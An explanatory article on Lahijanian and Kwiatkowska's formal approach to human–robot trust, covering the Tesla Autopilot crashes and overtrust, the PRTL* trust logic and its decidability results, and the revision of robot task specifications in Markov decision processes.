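# Morteza Lahijanian and Marta Kwiatkowska on social trust in autonomous systems

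## Why Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska called for a formal theory of trust

Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, drones and robots that help older people at home, are machines and programs that make decisions and act on them without a person approving each one. Anyone who shares a task with such a system has to decide how far to rely on it, such as whether to look away from the road or leave a frail parent alone with a robot for an afternoon. People make such decisions about one another all the time, based partly on trust. Social trust is this trust between people, here extended to relations between humans and robots. Many researchers study it through experiments and questionnaires, and some computer scientists also want to express it precisely enough for a computer to reason about it.

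Morteza Lahijanian works on algorithms that plan a robot's behaviour from an exact statement of its task and give guarantees about the result. Marta Kwiatkowska develops methods for checking systems that behave partly at random, and helped create PRISM, a widely used tool for this. In 2016 both were at Oxford, in a programme on mobile autonomy that the Oxford Robotics Institute and the computer science department ran jointly from March 2015 to February 2020. Kwiatkowska led its theme on safety, trust and integrity. Lahijanian wrote in a short 2017 article, *Defining trust helps robots behave*, that the programme aimed to remove the technical obstacles to large-scale use of mobile robots, and that understanding trust was key to their adoption. The goals of safety and adoption can conflict, because a company that wants people to adopt its robots would like them to trust the robots more, even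 when safety requires less trust.

### The argument of 2016

In *Social Trust* (2016), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska note that technical advances in the preceding decade gave robots a high level of autonomy and opened society to them. Citing recent catastrophic accidents, including a fatal Tesla crash, they argue that engineering progress alone cannot guarantee a safe and productive partnership between a human and a robot, and that researchers must also understand the role of social trust in such partnerships. They want a theory for expressing trust and reasoning about it in the context of decisions that affect whether humans and robots collaborate or compete. They call for collaboration across disciplines and offer the paper as groundwork.

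The mention of competition widens the subject beyond collaboration, such as a driver handing the steering to a car. A driver who wants the same gap in traffic as a driverless taxi is competing with it, and still has to judge what the taxi will do. Interest in trust was not limited to Oxford. AAAI's *Cross-Disciplinary Challenges for Autonomous Systems* also lists a paper on robot motion planning based on trust and another on probabilistic verification for cognitive models.

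A theory of trust needs a definition, and the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman gave an influential one in 1995. As Singh and Mayer restate it, trust is a party's willingness to make itself vulnerable, for a particular task, to another party that it cannot monitor or control. This definition separates trust from two things that everyday speech does not distinguish from it. The first is the prior judgement about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, which Mayer and his colleagues call trustworthiness. The second is the risky act that may follow. For example, a driver may judge that a car can keep its lane, become willing to let go of the wheel, and then let go.

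Kwiatkowska's work with Xiaowei Huang concerns cognitive trust, which is agent A's subjective evaluation of agent B's ability to complete a task. This evaluation may lead A to rely on B. Cognitive trust is closer to what Mayer and his colleagues call trustworthiness than to what they call trust. Engineers often use "trustworthy" differently, for a system that deserves to be relied on, whatever its users believe.

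### The Tesla crash and overtrust

The accident that Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska mentioned happened near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016. A truck turned left across a divided highway, and a Tesla Model S ran under its trailer at 74 mph, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for a set of driver aids that included cruise control and lane keeping. The symposium accepted the Oxford paper on September 12, 2016. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, adopted its report exactly a year later, so Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska wrote without the official findings.

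Those findings fit their concern well. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, but the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It warned him seven times to hold the wheel, and six of those warnings progressed to a chime. His last action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the impact. Both drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and respond, but the driver using Autopilot neither braked nor steered.

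No part of the car had broken. Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing its path, and it did not recognise this one. Other manufacturers' emergency braking had the same limit at the time. The driver relied on Autopilot for something it could not do. This is an example of overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its abilities justify. The idea owes much to John Lee and Katrina See, who studied how well people's trust in automation is calibrated, or matched to what the automation can do. *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda that followed a workshop in 2020, cites their definition of overtrust as poor calibration between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. On this view, increasing trust is an improvement only when a person trusts too little.

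The definition of trust given by Mayer and his colleagues fits this case oddly. Tesla's manual required drivers to stay fully attentive and keep their hands on the wheel, so a driver who obeyed it would have been monitoring the car all along and, by that definition, would not have been trusting it. The driver in this case treated Autopilot as something he could leave alone, even though it required supervision.

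Why he did so is less certain. The NTSB took his pattern of use as a sign of overreliance and poor understanding of the system's limits. It also wrote that he either did not know the manual's guidance or did not heed it, and it could not establish the reason for his inattention. The difference matters for prevention because a driver who overestimates a car needs better information, whereas one who knows its limits and takes the risk anyway needs a car that prevents this. Both would leave much the same record of hands off the wheel, which makes it difficult to infer trust from behaviour.

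The agency found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance ruled out. The manual restricted automatic steering to highways with controlled entry and exit. The car could detect the type of road, but it let him use Autopilot on other roads too.

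The NTSB therefore recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked for better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged, since a hand on the wheel is a poor indication of where the driver is looking. Tesla had already changed the software in September 2016. The new version shortened some of the hands-off intervals and locked drivers out of automatic steering for up to an hour after three alerts, but it still worked on any road with adequate lane markings.

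These recommendations support only part of the argument in *Social Trust*. The crash is good evidence that engineers must account for the driver's behavior. But they don't need a theory of trust to stop the system from running on unsuitable roads or to track the driver's eyes with a camera. A car able to detect crossing trucks might also have prevented this death. A theory of trust would be more useful for sensing engagement, because a car that adapts its warnings to its driver needs to estimate how heavily the driver is relying on it, and steering wheel torque proved a poor measure of that.

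### Users, designers and the courts

The official inquiries did not settle who was to blame. The NTSB does not assign fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, separately investigated the design and performance of the automated systems. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007* reports that the agency found no defect in the design of Tesla's crash-avoidance systems. This finding is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because a braking system can work as its makers intended while the product around it leads people to expect more.

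Juries and judges do have to apportion fault, and the leading case concerns a different crash. In April 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, drove his Model S through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his phone. The car killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a Miami jury found the driver mostly to blame but Tesla also responsible because of faulty technology (Fortune, 2025). The jury put Tesla's share at 33 percent (Carscoops, 2026), and the award against the company came to $243 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

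The dispute has since moved to a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the $200 million in punitive damages, Electrek reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, filed a brief opposing what it sees as a new duty on carmakers to adopt non-standard features, and listed the appeal as pending. That argument concerns how much a manufacturer must do to stop people from misusing its product, a design question the NTSB raised in 2017.

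Other cases have done little to settle it. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, reported that Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 death, which left no verdict on fault. In a Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her family's home, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Overtrust explains some Autopilot crashes, but may not explain all of them. Where it does contribute, the evidence suggests that both the user and the designer play a part. A theory that treated overtrust only as the user's mistake would leave out the design that encouraged it.

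### What "formal" means here

Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska wanted to approach trust with formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. A household robot can illustrate the basic concepts. Suppose the robot is in the hall and must go to the kitchen for a glass of water, while a baby sleeps in the bedroom. A specification is a precise statement, usually in a logic, of what a system must do or avoid. Here it is that the robot must stay out of the bedroom until it reaches the kitchen. Temporal logic is a formal language for such statements about order in time, and in it the specification becomes a short formula:

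¬bedroom U kitchen

The sign ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The formula is true of a run if the robot eventually reaches the kitchen without entering the bedroom first, so it is false if the robot stays in the hall forever.

The robot's movements are not fully predictable, so the designer describes them with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions and known probabilities for where each action leads. The states are the rooms, plus one for being stuck. From the hall, the robot can take a narrow passage, which leads to the kitchen with probability 0.9 and to the bedroom with probability 0.1, or it can try the door to the study, which opens with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot in the hall. From the study, it reaches the kitchen with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 its wheels catch in a rug and it stays stuck.

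A policy is a rule that says which action to take, given what has happened so far. "Always take the passage" is a policy, and it satisfies the specification with probability 0.9. "Try the study door once, and take the passage if it stays shut" does better:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.94

Model checking automatically determines whether a model of a system satisfies a specification. If the family requires a success probability of at least 0.92, a model checker will reject the policy that always takes the passage and accept the one that tries the door first.

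Synthesis is the automatic construction of a policy that satisfies a specification, or does so with the highest probability. For this robot the algorithm looks for the best value *v* obtainable from the hall, where the choice is between the passage and the door:

*v* = max(0.9, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × *v*)

The solution is *v* = 0.95, and the policy that achieves it is to keep trying the study door until it opens. Like all such results, this guarantee applies only to the model, so the real robot will do worse if the rug catches its wheels more often than one time in twenty.

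The calculation leaves out the family, including whether the parents believe the robot will succeed and whether they will go out and leave it alone with the baby. The questions Lahijanian listed in 2017 are about adding this missing part. He asked how to quantify trust, so that a model can include a parent's trust in the robot, and how to model its evolution, for example after the parent watches the robot get stuck. He also asked what logic could express specifications that involve trust, how to verify such specifications for a given partnership, and how to synthesise a system that guarantees them. He called synthesis a more prominent task than verification. It is also more ambitious, because the designer must find behaviour for the robot that keeps a person's trust within bounds. Kwiatkowska and Huang developed a logic that addresses how to express and verify these specifications. Separate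 work by Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska deals with robots for which even the best policy is not good enough.

### Whether trust has to come first

Lahijanian also made the stronger claim that researchers need to understand, formalise and express trust to design algorithms that produce trustworthy decisions, and hence an ethically reliable system. This is doubtful as a general statement, because a system can be trustworthy in the engineers' sense without a model of the user's trust. The household robot's policy is the best available in its model, and the designer found it without representing anyone's trust. Similarly, a car that will not engage Autopilot on an unsuitable road is safer whatever its driver thinks of it.

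His ethical examples do not support the claim either. He mentions a firefighting robot that must choose which of two people to save, and a care robot whose owner's instructions conflict with other people's interests. These robots lack a way to weigh lives and interests, and even a perfect measure of how far people trust them would not provide one.

The claim is much stronger for tasks in which the outcome depends on what the person does. Suppose a parent within earshot can free the robot when it gets stuck on the rug, and let *q* be the probability that a parent is there when that happens. The chance of success is then 0.95 + 0.05 × *q*, which ranges from 0.95 with nobody home to 1 with a parent always nearby. If parents wander off as they come to trust the robot, *q* falls, and a designer who treats it as fixed will overstate the safety of the partnership. The Williston crash had this structure,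 since the design required the driver to supervise and the driver did not.

Even so, the formula uses the parent's behaviour, which a designer could measure directly. Devitt (2018) similarly suggests that it may be better to consider people's reliance on other humans and systems, as a measure of risk aversion, instead of trust. To justify modelling trust itself, it has to predict reliance in situations nobody has yet observed, such as a new task or the day after a failure. Experiments with people have to determine whether it does.

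A more modest version of the Oxford position avoids the difficulty by separating safety from trust. *Verifiably Safe and Trusted Human-AI Systems* (2023) treats technical safety and social trustworthiness as two requirements for wide adoption, and calls for study of how different stakeholders come to see a system as trusted. On this view, engineers can pursue safety without waiting for a theory of trust, but they cannot assume that people will trust a safe system.

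### Winikoff's prerequisites

The computer scientist Michael Winikoff offered a rival account in The Conversation in 2017. He starts from nearly the same claim as Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, that building systems that work well is not enough. He then asks what must be in place before people can trust a system, rather than how to represent trust, and his answer includes features of both the machine and the society around it.

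One prerequisite for trust is explanation. Winikoff imagines software that assigns rescuers to places after a disaster. An assignment may look absurd to a rescuer but be right for the operation as a whole, and the rescuer is unlikely to trust it without an explanation. Another prerequisite is recourse, a way for people to get compensation when a system harms them. No system is perfect, and recourse makes it reasonable to accept one that sometimes fails. Winikoff also discusses verification as a basis for certification and trust, such as a guarantee that a car will never accelerate when it has detected another car directly ahead. In some settings, he thinks the system should also take account of human values, for example when a person with dementia wants to go for a walk alone and safety conflicts with autonomy.

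Both sides therefore value mathematical guarantees, and both think the problem needs psychology and philosophy as well as computer science. They differ over recourse, which depends on courts, insurers and legislatures and can't be supplied by a logic of trust. Winikoff worried that legal recourse would set individuals against multinational companies, and he pointed to New Zealand's accident compensation scheme as a possible model. The Key Largo case lends his worry some support, since Tesla's liability was still before an appeals court more than seven years after the crash.

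Winikoff's account is weaker on overtrust. People can trust a machine without any of his prerequisites, as the Williston driver did with a system that was not guaranteed to detect a crossing truck. The prerequisites make more sense as conditions for justified trust than as an account of when trust occurs. The prospect of compensation also could not have made that driver watch the road. Nobody had yet run experiments to test the list, and Winikoff himself called its items "educated guesses".

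Winikoff's example of what to verify concerns only the machine's decisions, and existing temporal logics can express it. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska wanted guarantees about the partnership between human and machine, for instance that a driver never comes to trust a car with a manoeuvre it cannot perform. To write that requirement down, a designer needs a logic that can refer to one agent's trust in another.

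## A logic for stating how far one agent trusts another

Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, introduced PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic), which can state how far one agent trusts another. Xiaowei Huang was then also at Oxford. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) extended the logic in a longer paper with the same title. Lahijanian did not co-write either paper, but the 2017 version cites his and Kwiatkowska's *Social Trust* for its overview of research on trust, and both versions use the Tesla crash as an example of overtrust.

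People sometimes say they trust a taxi service 99 percent. PRTL* is meant to define exactly what such a figure means and provide a way to calculate it from a person's experience and preferences.

### Trust as a set of beliefs

The concepts come from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council. In their theory, A's trust in B is relative to something A wants and consists of beliefs about B. Competence trust is A's belief that B can do the task, and disposition trust is A's belief that B is willing to do it. For example, a homeowner may be sure that a builder can mend her roof but doubt that he will turn up. Deciding to rely on B also involves dependence. The homeowner is strongly dependent on the builder if she can't get the roof mended without him, and weakly dependent if she could but is better off relying on him.

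Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argued against economists who reduce trust to an estimate of the chance that someone will perform. They imagine a father whose daughter is being walked home by a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not the probability that the boy will assault her, because any estimate of that risk needs a basis. The same overall chance of failure can also call for different remedies, such as training for an incompetent builder and a better contract for an unwilling one.

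They define a degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of A's beliefs about B's opportunity, B's ability and what B will do. They object only to a single number that isn't derived from such beliefs, so a logic faithful to their theory has to represent competence and disposition separately.

### An investment game with hidden goals

The model behind PRTL* extends the household robot's Markov decision process to a game in which every agent chooses an action. Huang and his co-authors illustrate it with a game from a 2016 talk by the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the $15 into $40 and then either shares it equally with her or keeps it all. If she withholds her money, nothing changes.

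A purely selfish Bob would keep the $40, so a selfish Alice who foresees this would withhold. But most people in experiments are willing to invest, as Huang and Kwiatkowska note. Kuipers accounted for this by changing Bob's payoffs, adding 5 for gaining Alice's trust and subtracting 20 for losing it. Sharing is then worth 25 to Bob, while keeping the money is worth 20. PRTL* leaves the payoffs unchanged and models what the players think of each other.

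Each agent has goals and an intention. Goals are general attitudes and usually stay fixed. Alice is either active and invests with probability 0.9, or passive and invests with probability 0.3. Bob is either an investor, who cares about long-term profit, or an opportunist. An intention is a commitment to a way of acting, and Bob's is either to share or to keep. The players see each other's actions but not each other's goals or intentions.

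The model also distinguishes an agent's legal intentions, which the model's rules allow, from its possible intentions, which the agent might adopt in its present frame of mind. Sharing and keeping are both legal for Bob, but if he is an opportunist, only keeping is possible.

Since Alice and Bob cannot see each other's goals, they start from prior probabilities, which the papers call preference functions. Bob's prior that Alice is active is 2/3. When she invests, he updates it by Bayes' rule:

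(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7

Bob's intention depends on his belief. In Huang and colleagues' example, Bob, when he is an investor, shares only if he believes with probability above 0.7 that Alice is active. His prior of 2/3 is too low, but his belief rises to 6/7 after Alice invests, which persuades him to share.

### Calculating Alice's trust

Suppose Alice has invested and Bob has not yet decided what to do. How far does she trust him to share? PRTL* answers with an average over the histories that Alice cannot tell apart, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

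trust = sum over histories *h* of be(*h*) × V(*h*)

Here be(*h*) is Alice's belief that *h* has happened, including the events in Bob's mind, and V(*h*) is a probability that Bob completes the task after *h*. For a statement that trust is at least *q*, V(*h*) comes from the best of Bob's legal intentions for competence trust, and from the worst of his possible intentions for disposition trust. The statement is true if the sum is at least *q*.

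There are two histories to consider, one in which Bob is an investor and one in which he is an opportunist. Alice's prior gives each a probability of 1/2, and her own decision to invest tells her nothing new about him. Huang and colleagues also discuss an alternative definition of disposition trust, which replaces Bob's possible intentions with Alice's expectations about them. She expects an investor to share with probability 3/4 and an opportunist never to share. Their numbers give the following results:

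| Bob's hidden goal | Alice's belief | V for competence | V for disposition | V for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Opportunist | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Alice's trust** | | **1** | **1/2** | **3/8** |

Alice is certain that Bob can share but unsure whether he will, so she should worry about his motives and not his skill. Castelfranchi and Falcone wanted to preserve this distinction between ability and willingness. The choice between the two versions of disposition trust also affects whether investing is worthwhile. If Bob shares with probability 1/2, investing returns $10 on average, the same amount Alice would have by withholding. If the probability is 3/8, investing returns only $7.50 on average.

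Statements that trust is at most *q* use the worst legal intention for competence and the best possible one for disposition, the reverse of statements that trust is at least *q*. Oddly, this makes Alice's competence trust that Bob will share both at least 1, because he is able to share, and at most 0, because he is able not to. Such statements are easier to understand as claims about how far Bob could raise or lower the probability that he shares.

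The logic defines dependence using the same concepts. In the 2017 paper, A strongly depends on B for a task if A has enough disposition trust in B but does not believe that the task will otherwise succeed with the required probability. The 2019 paper uses competence trust instead, and also counts cases in which B could spoil a task that would otherwise succeed. Bob depends on Alice in this sense, since he can't end up with more than his original $5 unless she invests. Weak dependence originally compared relying on B with doing nothing, but the 2019 paper compares relying on B with the best that A could do by changing its own intentions, which is closer to the informal idea of being better off.

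Formulas can also be nested to express Bob's belief about how far Alice trusts him, which he can act on to protect that trust. Huang and Kwiatkowska also suggest a test for overtrust. If an agency has rated Bob's reliability at *q*, a model checker can determine whether Alice's trust in him is higher than *q*. The test depends on the agency's rating being right, and it detects only one kind of overtrust. Castelfranchi and Falcone also count people as overconfident if they judge the other party correctly but accept too much risk. The test would not detect this in a driver who knew Autopilot's limits but looked away anyway.

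### What a computer can check

A designer could use PRTL* to require that a driver never comes to trust a car with a manoeuvre it cannot perform:

∀□ (unable → ¬DT≥0.5 [driver, car] manoeuvre)

The signs ∀□ mean "always, whatever happens", the arrow means "implies", and DT≥0.5 stands for disposition trust of at least 0.5. Getting a computer to check such a formula is harder than writing it down.

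Huang and colleagues proved that model checking for PRTL* is undecidable, even for formulas about the beliefs of a single agent. This means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Their proof uses probabilistic automata, which are machines that change state at random as they read a string of letters. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide whether some string brings such a machine to an accepting state with at least a given probability. If an agent sees the letters but not the machine's state, then after each string the agent's belief that the machine is in an accepting state equals the probability that it is. An algorithm that could tell whether this belief will ever reach the given probability could therefore also decide whether such a string exists, which is impossible.

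The problem is difficult because beliefs depend on the whole history, which can be arbitrarily long. The authors found three restricted versions that algorithms can solve.

The bounded version, BPRTL*, drops "until" and "always", so a formula covers only a fixed number of steps. It also limits how deeply beliefs and trust can be nested. Checking a formula takes at most exponential time in the size of the model. A designer could use BPRTL* to require that the driver does not overtrust the car in the next twenty steps, but not that he never overtrusts it. Its advantage is that intentions can still depend on beliefs, as Bob's do.

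The version called PRTL*₁ brings back "until" and "always", but places heavy restrictions on formulas and models. A formula can refer to only one agent's beliefs and trust, without nesting, and cannot express the probability that trust will arise. Intentions can no longer depend on beliefs. Along any run of the model, the truth of a statement about trust may depend only on which states the agent considers possible, not on how likely the agent thinks each one is. Even with these restrictions, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and all known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time.

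This loss is serious for partnerships like the one between the household robot and the parents, where the parents' trust affects whether they stay nearby. PRTL*₁ can express "never" but does not let trust affect behaviour, while BPRTL* allows this but cannot express "never".

Checking formulas in the last version, PQRTL*₁, takes only polynomial time, which the authors found surprising. This version covers only formulas of one narrow form, such as one stating that once a robot has finished a job that stays finished, its owner will, with some stated probability, eventually be certain of it. It can express complete certainty or complete trust, but cannot express a threshold such as 0.7 for either.

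In 2019 the authors had not yet built a model checker for PRTL*. They planned to start with the bounded version because they considered the other versions less practical. Drawel, Bentahar and Qu (2020), in *Computationally Grounded Quantitative Trust with Time*, devised a separate logic for degrees of trust, implemented a model-checking algorithm for it and tested it on a health-care scenario.

### Whether the numbers measure trust

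The standard definition of disposition trust uses Bob's real possible intentions, which Alice cannot see, so her trust can change even when her observations and beliefs do not. Suppose Bob's prior that Alice is active is 2/5 instead of 2/3. After she invests, his belief rises only to 2/3, which is below his threshold of 0.7, so he now keeps the money even if he is an investor. Alice's disposition trust falls from 1/2 to 0 under the standard definition but stays at 3/8 under the alternative one.

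Huang and colleagues recognise that the alternative may be more natural. They kept the standard definition because, under the alternative, a formula about Bob's belief in Alice's trust would require priors about other people's priors, which they wanted to avoid at an early stage. That simplification is reasonable for developing the mathematics, but the alternative fits much better with the idea that trust is A's subjective evaluation.

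The standard definition is also very sensitive to unlikely intentions, because it takes the worst possible one. If an investor kept the money one time in a hundred, keeping it would become one of his possible intentions, and Alice's disposition trust would again drop to 0. The authors advise modellers to give agents few possible intentions at any point, ideally only one, but people are rarely that predictable.

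The definition also merges ability and willingness, which Castelfranchi and Falcone separated. Disposition trust measures the chance that B will complete the task, so it includes B's ability and can never exceed competence trust. If the household robot reaches the kitchen with probability 0.95 and has no other intention, its owner's competence trust and disposition trust are both 0.95, even though the robot is entirely willing and only the rug can stop it. Disposition trust alone therefore does not measure willingness, but a designer can still diagnose the problem by comparing it with competence trust, since a gap between the two indicates doubts about willingness.

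The Tesla crash illustrates a more important limitation of PRTL*. Agents can disagree about one another's goals and intentions, but they all use the same probabilities for physical events. A driver who wrongly thinks that his car recognises crossing trucks is mistaken about its sensors and software, not its goals. A modeller could represent his mistake by treating the car's ability as a hidden goal, but PRTL* can't express it directly. This is awkward for a theory motivated by overtrust in machines, which often involves misjudging what they can do.

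The logic also does not require A to want what B is trusted to do. In one example formula from the 2019 paper, Alice can trust Bob with probability at least 0.9 to keep the money for himself. This is a legitimate formula in PRTL*, although with the numbers above it is false after she invests, because the value is 1/2. People would not ordinarily call this trust, but the operators measure only how confidently A can predict B, regardless of goodwill. Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory rules out such cases by tying trust to A's goals. PRTL* could not easily do the same, because its goals are labels such as "active" and "passive" rather than descriptions of outcomes.

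All the values depend on priors. Huang and Kwiatkowska expect these to reflect experience, personal preferences and social norms, and the 2019 paper suggests equal probabilities where nothing is known. It also mentions trust sensors, which try to detect a person's trust from brain activity and skin response, as a source of priors and a way to validate the model. None of this yet shows that a real Alice would have a prior of 1/2 or that her trust would change according to Bayes' rule. Testing that would require experiments on how people judge a machine's ability and intentions.

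In *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023) prefer to verify trust from what agents can do now rather than assume it from their past behaviour. They use Event-B, a method in which designers start with an abstract model and add detail in steps that they prove correct. This works well for judging whether a machine deserves to be relied on, but less well for finding out whether a particular person relies on it too much, because that requires knowing what the person believes.

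The problem of priors is easier when the robot does the trusting. Kwiatkowska's overview paper, *Cognitive reasoning and trust in human-robot interactions* (2017), covers how much robots should trust people as well as how much people should trust robots, and PRTL* treats both the same way. A car could start with a prior that its driver is attentive, update it from sensor data, and hand over control only if its trust in the driver is high enough. The engineers would choose that prior and could correct it with data from real drivers, so they would not have to guess anyone's state of mind before the trip.

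## Revising a robot's task when success is too unlikely

The trust logic can express how confident a parent is that a robot will finish a job, but it provides no way to handle a job that even the robot's best policy is likely to fail. The household robot that had to stay out of the bedroom could reach the kitchen with probability 0.95. If its best chance were 0.6, the family would have to accept the risk, give up on the job or change the instructions. *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off* (Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2016) presents a method for finding the best changes automatically.

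Synthesis methods usually treat the specification as a hard constraint, so they offer no alternative when even the best policy is unlikely to succeed. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska treat it as a soft constraint. The user states which departures from the task are tolerable and assigns each a penalty. The algorithm then looks for policies that make the best trade-off between the probability of completing the task, allowing for those departures, and the expected total penalty.

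### A robot carrying dishes

Their main example is a robot in a common room that must take a tray of dishes to the kitchen without breaking them or passing through the bedroom:

(¬break ∧ ¬bedroom) U (¬break ∧ kitchen)

An object partly blocks the way from the common room to the kitchen. If the robot goes straight there, it arrives safely with probability 0.6 and breaks the dishes with probability 0.4. If it goes through the bedroom, it will certainly deliver the dishes intact but violate the rule about the bedroom.

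The formula is written in co-safe linear temporal logic, where a finite run is enough to satisfy a formula. This logic can express tasks such as delivering dishes, but not patrolling a building forever.

The user sets a cost for substituting one label for another. In this example, treating the bedroom as the common room has a cost of 1. Treating the common room or the bedroom as the kitchen has a cost of 10, because the dishes never arrive. All other substitutions have costs so high that the robot will never use them, so broken dishes cannot count as a success.

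These costs define the distance to satisfaction, which is the smallest total cost of the substitutions that would make the robot's actual behaviour count as meeting the specification. When each place has one label, the formula is:

distance(*w*) = min over *w′* of the sum of *c*(*wᵢ*, *w′ᵢ*)

Here *w* is the sequence of labels that the robot produces, *w′* is any sequence of the same length that satisfies the task, and *c* is the cost of a substitution. If the robot passes through the common room, the bedroom and the kitchen, the closest acceptable sequence is common room, common room, kitchen, so the distance is 1. If it stays in the common room, that room has to count as the kitchen, so the distance is 10.

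The idea comes from *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015). In its example, a robot has to reach a pair of slippers without going on the carpets, but a carpet lies in the way. Missing the slippers costs 10 and crossing a carpet costs 1, so the best plan crosses one carpet. The method assumes the robot moves exactly as planned, and it sets one cost for replacing each label, whatever the replacement. The 2016 version allows for chance in the robot's movement and lets the cost depend on the replacement.

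### One model for all the allowed substitutions

The algorithm first turns the specification into an automaton, a graph that tracks progress on the task. For the dishes, the automaton has two states, waiting and finished. It moves from the first to the second when the robot reaches the kitchen. The algorithm then adds an edge for each tolerated substitution, weighted by its cost. One edge, with weight 1, lets the robot enter the bedroom while the automaton stays in the waiting state. Another, with weight 10, counts the common room as the kitchen and moves the automaton to the finished state.

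Next, the algorithm combines the automaton with the robot's Markov decision process (MDP). Each state of this product records where the robot is and how far the task has progressed. An action can have several outcomes, and the user may allow several readings of each outcome's label, so the algorithm makes one copy of the action for each combination of readings. For example, if a move can end in any of three cells and each cell has two permitted readings, the product contains 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 copies of that move. A policy for the product therefore determines both where the robot tries to go and which reading applies to the place where it ends up.

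A run receives a reward of 1 if it finishes the task, and it incurs a cost for every substitution. The expected reward is then the probability of success, and the expected total cost is the expected distance to satisfaction. The result is a two-objective problem on a single MDP.

Kwiatkowska had already worked on such problems in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008), which covers systems with several goals. For example, a server may have to answer two clients, and serving one better can mean serving the other worse. The best trade-offs, where no policy can improve one goal without worsening another, form a Pareto curve. Etessami and colleagues proved that the exact curve can have too many corners to compute in polynomial time, but that an algorithm can approximate it efficiently to any accuracy.

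For the dishes, the Pareto curve is a straight line. It runs from the direct route, with success probability 0.6 and cost 0, to the bedroom route, with success probability 1 and cost 1. A policy that takes the bedroom route with probability *p* gives

success = 0.6 + 0.4 × *p*, expected cost = *p*

so tossing a fair coin between the routes gives a success probability of 0.8 at an expected cost of 0.5. The user picks a point on the curve, and the algorithm returns a policy that achieves it.

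An expected cost of 0.5 means that the robot enters the bedroom on about half of its trips. On the others, it takes the direct route, with the full 0.4 risk of breaking the dishes. Mixing the routes is useful to someone with a fixed requirement, such as a success probability of at least 0.8, but unnecessary for someone who can put a cost *F* on broken dishes. The direct route then costs 0.4 × *F* on average and the bedroom route costs 1, so the bedroom route is better if *F* is above 2.5 and the direct route if *F* is below 2.5.

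In related work, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, including Lahijanian, ruled out randomised policies because they were interested in what a robot does in one deployment rather than on average over many (*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, 2026).

### The simulation

Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska tested the method on a simulated robot in a space with four rooms, obstacles and five regions of interest. They divided the floor into a 10 by 10 grid and represented the outer walls by one extra state, giving 101 states. The robot could stop or try to move in any of four directions, but its movements were unreliable. A move north, for instance, went as intended only half the time.

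In one task, the robot had to visit regions 2, 4 and 1 in that order. The user allowed empty floor to stand in for any of them, at a cost of 1 for region 2, 2 for region 4 and 3 for region 1. In the other task, the robot had to reach region 5 without passing through region 2. The user would accept region 4 instead at a cost of 1, region 1 at 5, region 3 at 10 and empty floor at 20. Neither task allowed a substitution that would excuse hitting an obstacle.

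| Task | Probability of success | Expected cost | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit regions 2, 4 and 1 | 0.36 | 0 | Follows the task as written |
| | 0.88 | 1.9 | Skips region 4 |
| | 0.99 | 4.0 | Also stops early where a collision is likely |
| | 1 | 5.7 | Stays where it started |
| Reach region 5 | 0.52 | 0 | Follows the task as written |
| | 0.67 | 0.63 | Goes to region 5 or region 4, depending on its chances |
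| | 0.88 | 4.4 | Goes to region 1 instead |
| | 0.98 | 9.8 | Goes to region 3 instead |

Region 4 was the main difficulty in the three-region task, and skipping it more than doubled the probability of success. Further improvements added much more expected cost relative to the gain in probability. Raising the probability from 0.36 to 0.88 added 1.9 to the expected cost, and raising it from 0.99 to 1 added almost as much, 1.7. A user who saw these figures might well settle for 0.88, or look for a way to make region 4 easier to reach.

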